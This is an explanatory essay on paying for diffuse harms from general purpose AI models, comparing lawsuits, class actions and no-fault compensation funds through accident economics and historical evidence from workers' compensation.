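# Compensation funds and individual claims for widespread harms from general purpose AI models

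## What diffuse harm is and the two ways of paying for it

A general purpose AI model is one that people can use for many different tasks. For example, people use the same model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT to draft letters, explain tax forms, write software and have company when they are lonely, and other companies build it into their own products. The European Union's AI Act defines the term similarly. In the European Commission's wording, such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however its developer puts it on the market.

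A general purpose AI model has many uses and users, so it can cause *diffuse harm*, which compensation law handles badly. Diffuse harm is spread over many people, and it is either small for each person or serious but hard to trace to its cause in any one case.

There are two main ways of paying for such harm. The people who suffer it can sue the developer, alone or in groups, or legislators can set up a *no-fault fund*, a scheme that pays eligible people without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Such schemes already exist for injuries at work, vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents.

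### Small losses and serious injuries

Diffuse harm can mean a small loss for each of many people. For example, a chatbot might give wrong advice about a tax deduction and thousands of people might pay a penalty, a company might leak its users' data, or a fraudster might clone a voice to trick someone's mother out of a few hundred dollars. These losses can add up to a large total. If five million people lose $40 each, the total is $200 million. But hardly anyone hires a lawyer over $40, and many of the five million will never notice the loss.

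Rare, serious injuries raise a different difficulty, which is establishing the cause. If someone has a mental health crisis after months of talking to a chatbot, the harm is serious enough to give them or their family strong reason to sue, but it is unclear whether the chatbot caused it. People also have such crises without using chatbots, and illness, bereavement or money trouble may have contributed. The chat logs show what the chatbot wrote but cannot show how the user would have fared without it.

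Both kinds of harm appear in the complaints that eight US state attorneys general filed against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in October 2026. The allegations include poor tax advice and the collection of children's data, but also dangerous medical advice and the encouragement of delusions (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

It is also often unclear whom to sue. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists model developers, application builders, deployers and users as sharing responsibility. It adds that outsiders struggle to trace a harm to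 a particular design choice, partly because companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk.

Not all harm from these models is diffuse. Tran also describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. That dispute involved one identifiable falsehood and one victim, who could be found without statistics. The claim never went ahead, and it would have raised difficult questions about which country's law applied.

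### What a claimant must prove in court

Most claims for accidental injury rest on *negligence*, which is liability only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, the claimant must establish a duty, a breach of that duty, causation and damage.

Duty means that the defendant owed the claimant care. This is easier to argue when the claimant is the developer's customer than when it is a stranger whom a customer harmed using the model.

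Breach means that the defendant fell short of reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Workers’ Compensation* (2020) explains the usual test through the old law of workplace accidents. An employer had to take a precaution only if it cost less than the expected cost of the accident, that is, the victim's loss multiplied by the probability that the accident would happen. The test takes its name, the Hand formula, from Judge Learned Hand, who made it explicit in a 1947 decision. Write *B* for the burden of the precaution, *P* for the probability of harm without it and *L* for the loss. Leaving the precaution out is then negligent when

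*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a check on medical answers would cost a developer $2 million a year and would prevent a $10 million harm that otherwise has a 30 percent chance of happening. The expected harm is $3 million, more than the check costs, so a developer that skips the check is negligent. If the check cost $4 million, the developer could lawfully skip it, and the people hurt as a result would get nothing under this rule.

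To make that argument, a claimant has to know which precautions were available, what they would have cost and how likely the harm looked at the time. The developer holds most of this information. Tran counts such gaps in evidence among the main reasons people harmed by AI systems struggle to win compensation.

Causation means that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Where a harm also has other possible causes, proving causation requires showing both *general causation*, that something can cause this kind of harm in a population, and *specific causation*, that it caused this particular person's harm. Imagine that 100 people in every million suffer a breakdown each year, and that among a million heavy chatbot users, otherwise like everybody else, the number is 130. That is good evidence that heavy use can cause breakdowns, but a judge cannot tell from it whether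 the claimant is one of the extra 30 or one of the 100 who would have fallen ill anyway.

Damage is a loss that the court recognises. Medical bills and lost wages qualify easily. It is harder to say what a person has lost when a company leaks their data but no criminal has used it yet, or when a chatbot dulls their critical thinking, which is another harm the states allege against OpenAI.

*Strict liability* is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant was careless. The claimant doesn't have to prove breach, which removes the argument over precautions and their cost, but still has to prove causation and damage. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) note in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* that even under strict liability, the defendant must have been able to foresee at least the type of harm. They argue that some machine-learning systems behave in ways nobody could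 foresee in the legal sense. If they are right, switching to strict liability would still leave some victims without a claim.

The history of American product law is another reason not to expect too much from the switch. US courts once announced strict liability for defective products in general, but Rabin (2005), in *The Renaissance of Accident Law Plans Revisited*, traces how they then went most of the way back to fault. Strict liability survived mainly for manufacturing defects, where one item is made worse than the others. For complaints about a product's design, most courts weigh its risks against its usefulness, and for complaints about a missing warning, they look at what was reasonable. Complaints that a chatbot flatters its users or carries no warning about long use look like design or warning claims, so a claimant who pleads strict liability may well end up arguing about reasonable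 care.

Claimants can also sue together in a *class action*, a single lawsuit that decides the similar claims of many people. One or a few named claimants sue on behalf of everybody in the same position. If a judge finds the claims similar enough, the judgment or settlement covers the whole group. Five million claims of $40 become one claim of $200 million, which is worth a lawyer's time. Bernard and Hendrix describe a proposed class action from October 2026 over children's data.

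Grouping claims is less useful for serious injuries, because evidence of what caused one person's breakdown does little to show what caused another's. California's courts have instead gathered many of the injury suits against OpenAI into a coordinated proceeding, which avoids duplicate work but keeps each person's claim separate.

### The five choices that define a fund

No-fault funds differ so much that a reader can learn little from the name alone. *Global landscape analysis of no-fault compensation programmes for vaccine injuries* (Mungwira, Guillard and colleagues, 2020) compares schemes by six features. One is how officials process a claim, and the other five correspond to choices that the designer of any fund has to make.

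The designer of a fund first has to say who is eligible. Existing funds mostly rely on an event or relationship that leaves a record, such as a vaccination, a hospital birth or a job. Talking to a chatbot also leaves a record, but the developer usually holds it, and someone harmed by another person's use of a model may not appear in any record.

Under a no-fault scheme, a claimant must still prove what caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Mungwira and colleagues found that every vaccine scheme they reviewed required evidence of a causal link, and that most used the standard of "more likely than not". A scheme can lighten that burden by presuming causation. *The Model of “Informed Refusal” for Vaccination* describes how the American vaccine fund does this: the law presumes that the vaccine caused an injury if the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time after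 the vaccination. A finding of general causation, made once for all claimants, then takes the place of proof of specific causation in each case.

A third choice is which losses the fund covers. Schemes normally cover medical costs and part of lost earnings, but they differ on pain and suffering. Florida and Virginia both run funds for babies who suffer certain neurological injuries at birth. When Rabin compared them, Florida paid families up to $100,000 for pain and suffering and Virginia paid nothing for it.

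A fund also needs a source of money and a rule for setting contributions. Taxpayers financed the fund for victims of the September 11, 2001, attacks, but more often the industry concerned provides the money. A *flat levy* is a contribution that does not depend on the harm the payer causes. For example, doctors and hospitals in the two birth-injury funds pay a fixed annual fee, whatever their record. *Experience rating* bases each payer's contribution on its own claims record, so payers with more claims pay more.

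The last choice is whether people may still sue. Under an *exclusive remedy* rule, people covered by a fund may not. Some American states with no-fault motor insurance are less strict and allow lawsuits above a threshold of severity, while others allow lawsuits generally but stop people from collecting twice for the same loss. How strictly legislators and judges limit lawsuits matters a good deal in practice. Florida and Virginia both meant their birth-injury funds to replace most lawsuits, but Florida's courts read the rule loosely. In a 1997 study that Rabin cites, about half of the Florida claimants had first gone to court, compared with about 14 percent of the families in Virginia.

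Workers' compensation, the insurance for injuries at work, illustrates all five choices. Nearly all American employees are eligible. An injured worker has to show that the injury or illness came from the job, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The scheme pays all medical costs, part of lost wages, and benefits to surviving relatives, but nothing for pain and suffering. Employers finance it, mostly through insurance whose price reflects the type of work and the employer's own claims record. It is the worker's only remedy against the employer, although the worker may still sue an outsider such as the maker of a faulty machine. The American programmes covered nearly 150 million jobs in 2023 and paid $64.1 billion in benefits (Murphy and Welch, 2026, *Workers' Compensation*).

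Employers accepted this arrangement partly because the courts had become riskier for them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the number of states with laws limiting employers' defences in accident cases rose from seven in 1900 to 23 by 1911, just as the first compensation laws were passing. Problems with lawsuits also led to the birth-injury funds, which were created after insurers in many states had raised premiums for obstetricians or cut back their cover. Such funds are still exceptions. Rabin's survey of the decades after 1970 found new American funds only for narrow categories of accidental harm, while fault remained the main basis of liability for car accidents, medical injuries and defective products. A fund for general purpose models would have to cover a technology whose uses are not so narrow.

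### Why the choice is live in late 2026

Lawsuits against developers are multiplying. States and private claimants filed 13 complaints against OpenAI over two days in October 2026, and by December the coordinated group in San Francisco had grown to 33 suits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Members of Congress have put forward bills that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026) or would hold developers and operators of AI agents responsible for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Researchers have proposed funds. Erdélyi and Erdélyi want guarantee schemes financed at least partly by the AI industry, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests spreading across the industry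 any part of a catastrophic loss that the responsible company cannot pay.

The comparison between lawsuits and funds depends on two questions. The first is how well each encourages developers to make their models safe. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to prevent it. A successful lawsuit makes the responsible developer pay, but developers pay nothing for harm that nobody notices or can prove. A fund can cover more of the harm, but under a flat levy a careful developer pays as much as a reckless one. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance on its own invites moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the cost. The same concern applies to a fund with flat contributions.

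The other question is how much proof of harm each system requires, and whether claimants can supply it. The answer also affects developers' incentives to prevent harm. If claimants have to prove that a model caused their own injury (specific causation), many people whom a model did injure will lose, and the developer will pay for only part of the harm. If a fund drops that requirement, it will also pay people whose injuries had other causes, and developers may have to cover losses that their safety measures could not have prevented.

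## Economic theory: how each system changes a developer's spending on safety

Paying victims is only one aim of accident law. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi urged reformers to judge compensation schemes by several criteria, which Rabin lists as justice, risk prevention, loss spreading and administrative cost.

Economists have mostly studied prevention, and Shavell (2008) explains why in *Liability for Accidents*. Insurance compensates people much more cheaply than lawsuits do, so if lawsuits made nobody more careful, it would be best to drop them and rely on insurance. Similarly, a no-fault fund that pays victims but gives developers no reason to prevent harm is a kind of insurance, and it is worth having only if it insures people better than the policies they could already buy.

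### The accident model

The standard model of accidents, which Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, sets out at length, starts with a firm that can spend money on care. Write *x* for that spending, *p*(*x*) for the probability of harm once the firm has spent it, and *H* for the size of the harm. Spending more makes harm less likely. Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of care is the one that makes

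*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

as small as possible.

Suppose a model has 50 million users, and each year 1 percent of them lose $100 each by following a wrong answer about their taxes. Those 500,000 people lose $50 million in total. The developer could add a check on tax answers that costs $10 million a year and halves the losses. The check is worth having because it would cut the total annual cost to society from $50 million to $35 million, which is $10 million for the check plus $25 million in remaining losses.

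The best level of care minimizes the total of safety spending and losses, even if more spending would reduce the losses further. If a second check cost another $20 million and halved the losses again, to $12.5 million, the total would rise from $35 million to $42.5 million. Society would therefore do better to accept the $25 million in losses left after the first check.

A developer that never has to pay for harm will add neither check, unless it has some other reason to, because checks cost money and bring in no revenue. Under strict liability, the developer pays for its own precautions and for all the harm, so the choice that minimizes its costs also minimizes the total cost to society. It adds the first check, which costs $10 million and saves it $25 million, and leaves out the second, which would cost $20 million and save it $12.5 million.

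Negligence leads to the same choice for a different reason. Suppose the court correctly decides that reasonable care includes the first check but not the second. Without the first check, the developer is liable for the whole $50 million. Adding it costs $10 million and frees the developer from liability, so the developer adds it. The victims bear the remaining $25 million in losses themselves.

Both results assume that the developer pays for all the harm for which the law makes it liable. With diffuse harm it rarely will. The *developer's share of harm*, written *s*, is the fraction of each extra dollar of harm that the developer ends up paying. A developer that looks only at its own costs will try to keep

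*x* + *s* × *p*(*x*)*H*

as small as possible. The check still costs it $10 million but now saves it only *s* × $25 million, so it adds the check only if *s* is greater than 0.4. A small *s* rules out all but the cheapest precautions. At *s* = 0.02, a dollar spent on care has to prevent $50 of harm before it pays for itself.

A developer's incentive to spend on safety depends on how much its payment rises with each extra dollar of harm, not on the total it pays. If it pays $50 million a year whatever it does, the payment gives it no reason to prevent any losses, even if the money covers all of them.

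### Five ways of paying for the same losses

The value of *s* depends on how victims claim and on how a fund sets its contributions. The five arrangements below all apply to the same $50 million of losses.

| Arrangement | Developer's share of harm (*s*) | Yearly saving to the developer from the check | Does it add the $10 million check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual claims; 2% of victims recover | 0.02 | $0.5 million | No |
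| Class action that recovers everything half the time | 0.50 | $12.5 million | Yes |
| Fund financed by a fixed tax per user | 0 | Nothing | No |
| Fund with costs split by market share; the developer has a quarter of the market | 0.25 | $6.25 million | No |
| Fund with 60% take-up and 80% experience rating | 0.48 | $12 million | Yes |

When people must sue individually, almost everyone gives up. In a nearly identical example from Shavell, the loss is $100, suing costs $200, and the firm could have prevented the loss cheaply. Shavell uses it to show that people may sue less than is good for society. A class action makes the claims worth bringing. The class action may fail, but a developer that considers a one-in-two chance of paying for all the losses will add the safety check.

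The tax per user is a flat levy, so the developer would pay the same with the check as without it.

Unlike a fixed tax, splitting a fund's costs by market share makes each developer's contribution depend on harm, but the harm is that of the whole industry. When the developer adds the check, the fund pays out $25 million less. The developer keeps a quarter of that saving and its competitors get the rest. It also pays for a quarter of the harm its competitors cause, which it cannot prevent.

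In the last row, 60 percent of the people entitled to compensation claim it (the *take-up rate*). Experience rating of 80 percent means that for each dollar the fund pays out for harm from the developer's model, the developer's contribution rises by 80 cents and other payers cover the remaining 20 cents. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.48.

Experience rating is likely to work better for AI developers than for drivers. Rabin considers it close to impossible, in contrast to the workplace, to rate individual drivers with any precision. He also thinks higher prices would matter mainly for the worst repeat offenders, whom civil liability hardly influences. Most drivers go years without an accident, so their records contain little information. A developer whose model causes half a million losses a year would have a very informative record, if the victims claim and the fund can tell whose model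 was responsible.

Under some versions of negligence, the threshold is 0.2 rather than 0.4. Shavell points out that a negligent party's liability can jump to cover all losses, including those that proper care would not have prevented. A developer that leaves out the check may then be liable for all $50 million, including the half that the check would not have prevented. Leaving it out costs the developer *s* × $50 million, so the check pays for itself once *s* exceeds 0.2. Negligence can therefore give the developer a financial reason to run the check even when many victims never sue.

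Grady and Kahan qualified this point in the 1980s. If the court holds the developer liable only for losses that the missing check would have prevented, the jump disappears and the threshold returns to 0.4. Which version applies depends on whether anyone can tell which victims the check would have protected. This might be possible for tax advice, since an expert could test which answers the check would have caught, but it would be much harder for a mental health crisis. Individual claims in which 2 percent of victims recover fall below both thresholds.

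### How widely developers release a model

A developer chooses both how carefully to build a model and how many people to sell it to. More users mean more harm, even when the model is as safe as anyone could reasonably make it. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) introduced this distinction between the level of care and the level of activity, which is the main reason economists give for preferring strict liability in dangerous fields.

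Suppose running the model costs $10 per user a year, the check adds 20 cents, and the remaining losses average 50 cents per user. In a competitive market, the price under strict liability will equal the full cost of $10.70. Under negligence it will be $10.20, because a developer with the check owes nothing for the remaining losses. Someone who gets $10.40 worth of use from the model and doesn't know about the risk will subscribe at the lower price, even though serving them costs society more than they gain. A 50-cent distortion is trivial, but negligence would encourage a good deal of overuse if the product were a chatbot companion that caused injuries averaging $5 per user even after every reasonable precaution.

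Courts don't correct for this. Shavell observes that they never hold a firm liable for producing too much, because to do so they would have to weigh the costs of production against every customer's benefit from the product.

The flat levy improves decisions about release more than decisions about care. A tax of $1 per user equals the average harm from the unchecked model, so it raises the price by about the right amount and discourages people who would get little from the model, but it gives the developer no reason to add the check. If legislators set a higher rate for riskier uses or younger users, developers would have a reason to limit those releases. A fixed annual fee per company would not change a model's design or its number of users unless it drove the company out of the market.

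Negligence also has little effect on precautions that courts can't observe, and research into safer designs is an important example for AI. To find a developer negligent for not doing this research, a court would have to work out what it would have cost and how likely it had seemed to succeed. Shavell adds that starting the research can create evidence that an opportunity existed, so a firm may prefer not to start. Strict liability and experience rating avoid this problem because the developer pays for the harm regardless of that evidence.

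American courts nevertheless apply strict liability sparingly. They generally require an activity to be both dangerous and uncommon, according to *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018). Shavell considers the second requirement a mistake. A model with 50 million users would probably not count as uncommon, even though having so many users makes the total harm large.

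### Charging more when few victims claim

If only a few victims recover damages, a court can make the developer pay each of them more. When the probability of paying for a given harm is *s*, multiplying damages by 1/*s* makes the expected payment equal the full harm. With individual claims, the multiplier is 1/0.02, or 50. Each of the 10,000 successful claimants would receive $5,000 for a $100 loss, and the developer would pay a total of $50 million, or $25 million if it added the check. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award extra damages only where the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability.

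American courts award punitive damages for other reasons, chiefly malice or outrageous conduct, and the law limits the amounts. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, the US Supreme Court capped them in maritime cases at the amount of the ordinary damages. *Punitive Damages by Numbers* argues that this one-to-one ratio lacks a sound scientific basis and warns that it may influence other kinds of cases. If a court applied the same ratio to the tax losses, each claimant would get at most $200, and *s* would rise from 0.02 to 0.04.

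The multiplier also attracts more claims, because many people who would not sue for $100 would sue for $5,000. If 10 percent of victims sued and won, the developer would pay $250 million for $50 million of harm, and it might withdraw a useful product. A judge would therefore have to predict how many people will claim after hearing about the award.

A fund can avoid this problem because what a developer pays doesn't have to equal what victims receive. Suppose the fund estimates, perhaps from surveys, that 60 percent of victims claim. It could pay each claimant $100 and charge the developer $1.67 for every dollar paid out. The developer's share would then be 1, and no victim would receive a windfall. Of the $50 million collected, $30 million would go to claimants and $20 million would remain for administration or other public purposes. Shavell's analysis supports separating the two amounts,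 because it shows that fines paid to the state can give both injurers and victims the right incentives where no liability rule can. The main weakness is the estimate of how many victims don't claim, which developers would have good reason to dispute.

### Harm that exceeds the developer's assets

A company cannot pay more than it has. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*: an injurer whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause ignores the harm it could not pay for. Suppose the tax model's developer is worth $20 billion and also runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected payment is only $20 million, so its share is 0.2. It would refuse to spend $30 million a year to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent more than three times as much expected harm.

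The possibility of bankruptcy most weakens a developer's incentive to spend on precautions that make a disaster smaller. Reducing the harm from $100 billion to $50 billion would save the developer nothing if either amount would bankrupt it. Shavell gives the example of an extra concrete shell around a reactor core, which helps only in an accident that would ruin the plant's owner anyway.

When tax losses total $50 million a year, this problem hardly affects a large developer. It matters more for a small firm that adapts an openly available model, and for injuries that build up for years before anyone sues.

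One common response is to make developers buy insurance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that developers of the most advanced models carry compulsory cover for events that cause, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe. They would be strictly liable, up to a cap set well above what they could pay from their own assets. Trout doubts that a cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them scale back their activities.

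Trout also argues that the developers that most underestimate the risk may be the most successful, because they spend less on avoiding it. An annual premium turns a remote and uncertain cost into one that even an overconfident company has to budget for.

Whether insurance improves safety depends on which precautions insurers can observe. Shavell gives the example of a firm facing a $1 million liability for fire. If extinguishers cut the risk from 5 percent to 1 percent, an insurer that can verify the firm has them will lower the premium by $40,000, so the firm will buy them if they cost less than that. But the insurer can't easily observe how carefully workers handle flammable materials. Full cover then removes the firm's reason to train workers to be careful, and forcing a firm with few assets to buy full cover can make it less careful. Similarly, an insurer could verify that a chatbot has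 a particular filter but would find it harder to judge how thoroughly the developer's staff test a new version. Trout accepts that premiums and inspections alone won't bring care up to the ideal level. He expects insurers of catastrophes to also fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules, because they would pool their capacity and so would not compete with one another.

Insurance also cannot make up for missing claims. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments sent to that group, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance alone would not make AI companies bear the costs they create, because premiums stop reflecting risk if companies escape liability. In the tax example with individual claims, an insurer would expect to pay out $1 million a year on $50 million of harm. The largest discount it could offer for the $10 million check is $500,000.

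### Legal costs, victims' care and mistakes by courts

Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits in the American system cost, on average, a dollar or more in legal and other expenses for each dollar that reaches a victim. Accident insurance can cost far less to run, sometimes under 10 cents for each dollar paid.

These costs can use up most of the benefit when a class action leads the developer to run the check. The check costs $10 million a year and prevents $25 million of losses, so society gains $15 million. Users still lose $25 million, and a class action that succeeds half the time pays them $12.5 million a year on average. If each dollar paid requires a dollar of costs, litigation costs another $12.5 million and the gain shrinks to $2.5 million. The experience-rated fund leads to the same check and pays out $15 million. Its running costs would have to reach about 83 cents per dollar paid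 to equal those of the class action.

That comparison slightly overstates the fund's cost advantage. Accident insurers have low costs partly because they rarely have to investigate who caused a loss, whereas an experience-rated fund has to decide which developer's model was involved. Lawsuits could also cost less. Shavell readily imagines simpler courts that set damages from a table, and he notes that French and German litigation may cost much less than American litigation.

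Legal costs give a developer more reason to take care, because a developer that is sued has to pay its own lawyers as well as any damages. It usually doesn't have to pay the victims' legal fees or the court's expenses, although Shavell argues that it should, since they are also costs of the accident.

Victims can often reduce the risk themselves. A user might check a chatbot's tax answer against the official instructions, but has less reason to do so if someone will refund every loss. The law has traditionally dealt with this through the defence of *contributory negligence*, which denies compensation to careless victims. Shavell shows that strict liability with this defence can lead both sides to take proper care, if the court knows how much care the user should take. A fund could instead make users bear the first $20 of each loss while still charging the developer for the whole loss. This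 problem mostly disappears for serious injuries, because money never fully makes up for them and people want to avoid them anyway.

Courts also make mistakes, which tend to increase care under negligence. A firm wrongly found negligent pays for the whole harm, while a firm that skips a precaution and escapes liability saves only the cost of that precaution. Shavell gives an example where moderate care is best for society. When courts often misjudge how careful a firm has been, moderate care costs the firm 6.3 on average, including the risk of wrongful liability, and high care costs it 5.45, so the firm chooses high care. A developer might likewise make its chatbot refuse every question about medicine or tax, including those it could have answered well. Errors in valuing losses distort care less, because the developer's expected payment equals the expected harm as long as courts' valuations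 are right on average.

Mistakes about causation can raise or lower *s*. In the earlier example of breakdowns, 130 heavy users in a million fell ill each year, but 100 of them would have done so anyway. The *attributable fraction*, the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure, is 30 out of 130, or 23 percent. A court that requires proof that the chatbot was more likely than not the cause will reject all 130 claims, and the developer will pay for none of the 30 injuries it caused. If there were 110 extra cases instead of 30, the fraction would be 52 percent, and the developer would pay for all 210 cases, including the 100 it did not cause.

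Shavell describes an alternative in which each claimant receives damages in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. Each of the 130 people would get 23 percent of their loss. The total equals the full loss of 30 people, which is what the developer caused, so its share is 1. Courts have seldom used this rule, and it would lead to more claims because anyone with even a small chance of being a victim could sue.

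If a fund pays everyone and charges the developer for all 130 cases, the overcharge gives the developer no reason to spend too much on ordinary precautions. A safeguard that prevents 15 of the 30 extra cases still saves it the cost of exactly 15. But the developer may withdraw a product whose benefits exceed the harm it causes, because it can avoid paying for the 100 unrelated cases only by losing the users involved. A fund that pays generously can limit this effect by charging developers only for the attributable fraction and financing the rest from taxes.

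### Several firms behind one harm

When several companies sell similar products, a victim may not know whose product caused the harm. Some American courts faced this problem with DES, a drug that many companies made, and held each maker liable for damages in proportion to its market share. A company with 20 percent of the market that pays 20 percent of every claim pays about as much in total as if it had paid in full for only the harm it caused.

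That holds only if the products are equally dangerous. Shavell notes that if two products each have half the market and one is twice as risky, its maker should bear two thirds of the damages. AI models differ in risk, and the differences change with each new version, so fixed market shares would soon fail to match the models' risks. Recalculating the shares whenever a developer made its model safer would restore the incentive to do so, but the rule would then amount to experience rating.

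Sharing costs may still encourage companies to monitor one another. Trout describes how American nuclear operators inspect each other's plants through an industry body, and he attributes the body's success partly to peer pressure and the operators' shared dependence on public trust. Similar monitoring might have some effect among three or four large AI developers, though inspecting a competitor's training methods is quite different from inspecting a power station.

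Firms can also contribute to the same harm at different stages, for example when one company trains a model and another builds the tax application. If a court splits the damages equally, each has a share of 0.5 and may reject precautions worth taking. A contract can correct these incentives, for instance by making the application builder pay for errors that only it could have caught. Weil and Arnold would give companies and their customers wide freedom to allocate liability by contract, but not where the victim is a third party who didn't agree to it.

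### Reputation and regulation

A developer also has a reason to take care if users will pay more for a safer model. Users of the tax model lose an average of $1 each a year, and the check reduces this to 50 cents. If all of them knew that, they would pay up to 50 cents more a year for the checked version. The developer could then earn an extra $25 million from a check that costs $10 million, so it would add the check even without liability.

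Few consumers know the exact risks of a particular company's product. Shavell thinks commercial customers are better informed because they buy often and in quantity, so a bank that licenses a model may insist on safeguards that an ordinary chatbot user would never think of. Concern for its reputation also gives a developer much less reason to protect people who aren't its customers. A mother who loses money to a voice-cloning scam, for example, has no subscription to cancel.

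Compensation can weaken the effect of reputation. Suppose 45 percent of users know about the risk and would together pay $11.25 million for the check, just enough for the developer to build it. A fund with a flat levy then refunds 60 percent of losses. The informed users now bear only 40 percent of the harm, so the check is worth only $4.5 million to them, and the developer drops it. Such a fund could therefore leave a product less safe than if there were no compensation. Experience rating prevents this by charging the developer for the harm its users no longer bear.

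A regulator could order the developer to add the check, whatever the value of *s*. Shavell sees regulation as the better instrument when harm is hard for victims to notice or when firms lack the assets to pay for it. But the regulator has to know that the first check is worth its cost and the second is not, and with a new technology the developer will usually know this sooner.

Weil and Arnold argue for liability mainly because of that uncertainty. Liability lets companies choose their own precautions and charges them according to the harm that follows, which Weil and Arnold compare to a price on carbon emissions. They consider a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance, but they expect that harm can usually be traced to a particular system afterwards.

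That expectation is more plausible for a hacking incident than for diffuse harm, where the main difficulty is tracing the cause. Small losses that recur every year may be easier to measure than Weil and Arnold suggest. If surveys or audits could estimate how much users lost to wrong tax answers last year, a fund could use the estimate to set this year's contribution without identifying each victim. The contribution would resemble the tax they rule out, except that it would be based on past harm instead of predicted risk.

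### What theory leaves to data

A developer's incentive to spend on safety depends more on the rule that links its payments to its own harm than on whether a court or an agency pays victims. In the example, the class action and the experience-rated fund lead to almost the same share, 0.50 and 0.48, while two funds that pay victims identical benefits can have shares of 0 and 0.48. Some evidence from motor insurance supports this. Winkler's *Effects of No-Fault Auto Insurance on Safety Incentives*, which covered 29 countries, found that limits on experience rating, rather than no-fault rules themselves, appeared to make drivers less careful.

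Theory does not determine the numbers that go into *s*, and small changes in them reverse the result. With 80 percent experience rating, the developer includes the check under the fund only if more than half of the victims claim. A class action that succeeds half the time but settles for 30 cents on the dollar has a share of 0.15, not 0.50, and the developer leaves the check out. Choosing between the two systems requires evidence on how many people claim, how much they recover, and how closely contributions follow each payer's record.

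Companies may not respond to these prices as the economic model assumes. Managers may overlook a cost that arrives years after a release, or underestimate the chance of a lawsuit. Employers and drivers have faced different pricing rules for decades, so their accident records can be used to test the assumption.

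## Statistical studies of workers' compensation and no-fault motor insurance

Between 1911 and 1921, 43 American states replaced lawsuits over workplace injuries with workers' compensation. In the 1970s, 16 states limited lawsuits over car accidents and required drivers' own insurers to pay for their injuries. Neither change happened everywhere at once, so economists can compare accident rates in states that had switched with rates in states that had not.

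The most reliable of these comparisons use deaths. Fishback and Kantor (2000) point out in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* that employers could not easily conceal a death. Reports of other injuries rose enormously once workers' compensation began, presumably because workers had a reason to report injuries they could collect for.

### What the switch cost employers

Families received much more for a workplace death under workers' compensation than under negligence law, even though the new scheme could in principle have made accidents cheaper for employers. It paid at most two thirds of lost wages, while a worker who won a negligence case was supposed to recover the whole loss. Fishback and Kantor found that, under negligence law, families who received anything for a death got about one year of the worker's earnings on average, and the average was about half a year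 when families who got nothing were included. Under workers' compensation, almost every family received death benefits, which in most states were worth between about two and eight years' earnings.

Employers' accounts show a similar rise for injuries of all kinds. Wisconsin employers paid injured workers 24.5 cents for every $100 of wages in 1906, and 82 cents in 1913, under workers' compensation. The Stonega coal company's payments rose from 97 cents to $1.70 in Virginia, which had one of the least generous laws. Workers also kept more of the money. Lawyers took roughly 13 to 23 percent of all payments under negligence law, and probably less than 5 percent afterwards.

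The switch therefore raised the share of the harm that employers paid for. Insurers charged dangerous industries more and adjusted individual firms' premiums after inspections, although they rated single firms less accurately than whole industries. Studies of this period test what happens when a no-fault scheme makes injurers pay more than lawsuits did, so they provide little evidence about a fund that would let injurers pay less.

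Many employers recovered the cost of workers' compensation by paying lower wages. Fishback and Kantor compared wages across states and years, allowing for product prices, skills and other influences. For each extra cent of expected accident benefits, hourly pay fell by about 1.7 cents in coal mining and 1 cent in the lumber industry. Insuring a cent of benefits cost an employer about 1.67 cents, so coal miners in effect paid the full cost of their insurance. Unionised building workers' pay did not fall measurably.

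Employers still have an incentive to prevent accidents despite these pay cuts. If competition lowers wages by the scheme's average cost, an employer with a below-average premium keeps the difference.

Miners who paid for their own compensation may still have gained from it, because it insured them better than the policies they could already buy. Private insurers knew little about how careful each worker was, so they limited the cover they sold. Aetna capped some coal miners' accidental death cover at $250, while physicians could buy up to $10,000.

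Many families relied on savings instead. Fishback and Kantor examined a federal survey of 7,475 working-class households from 1917 to 1919. They estimated that a worker who moved from Virginia, which still relied on negligence law, to Maryland, which had workers' compensation, could save less by an amount equal to 18 to 25 percent of the average household's saving. In their model, workers' compensation reduces saving only if people had been unable to buy as much insurance as they wanted.

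### Deaths in factories and coal mines

The earlier *employers' liability laws* kept the negligence rule but limited employers' defences, such as the rule that a worker could not collect if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Economists have estimated how these laws and workers' compensation affected accidents, and Fishback and Kantor bring the results together.

| Accidents studied | Data | After employers' liability laws | After workers' compensation |
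|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery deaths (Chelius) | 26 states, 1900–1940 | Fell | Fell |
| Machinery deaths (Buffum) | Same data, more control variables | — | Smaller fall, possibly due to chance |
| Railroad accidents (Buffum) | Federal law of 1906 | Fell | — |
| Coal mining deaths (Fishback) | 23 states, 1903–1930 | Rose 20% | Rose 28% |
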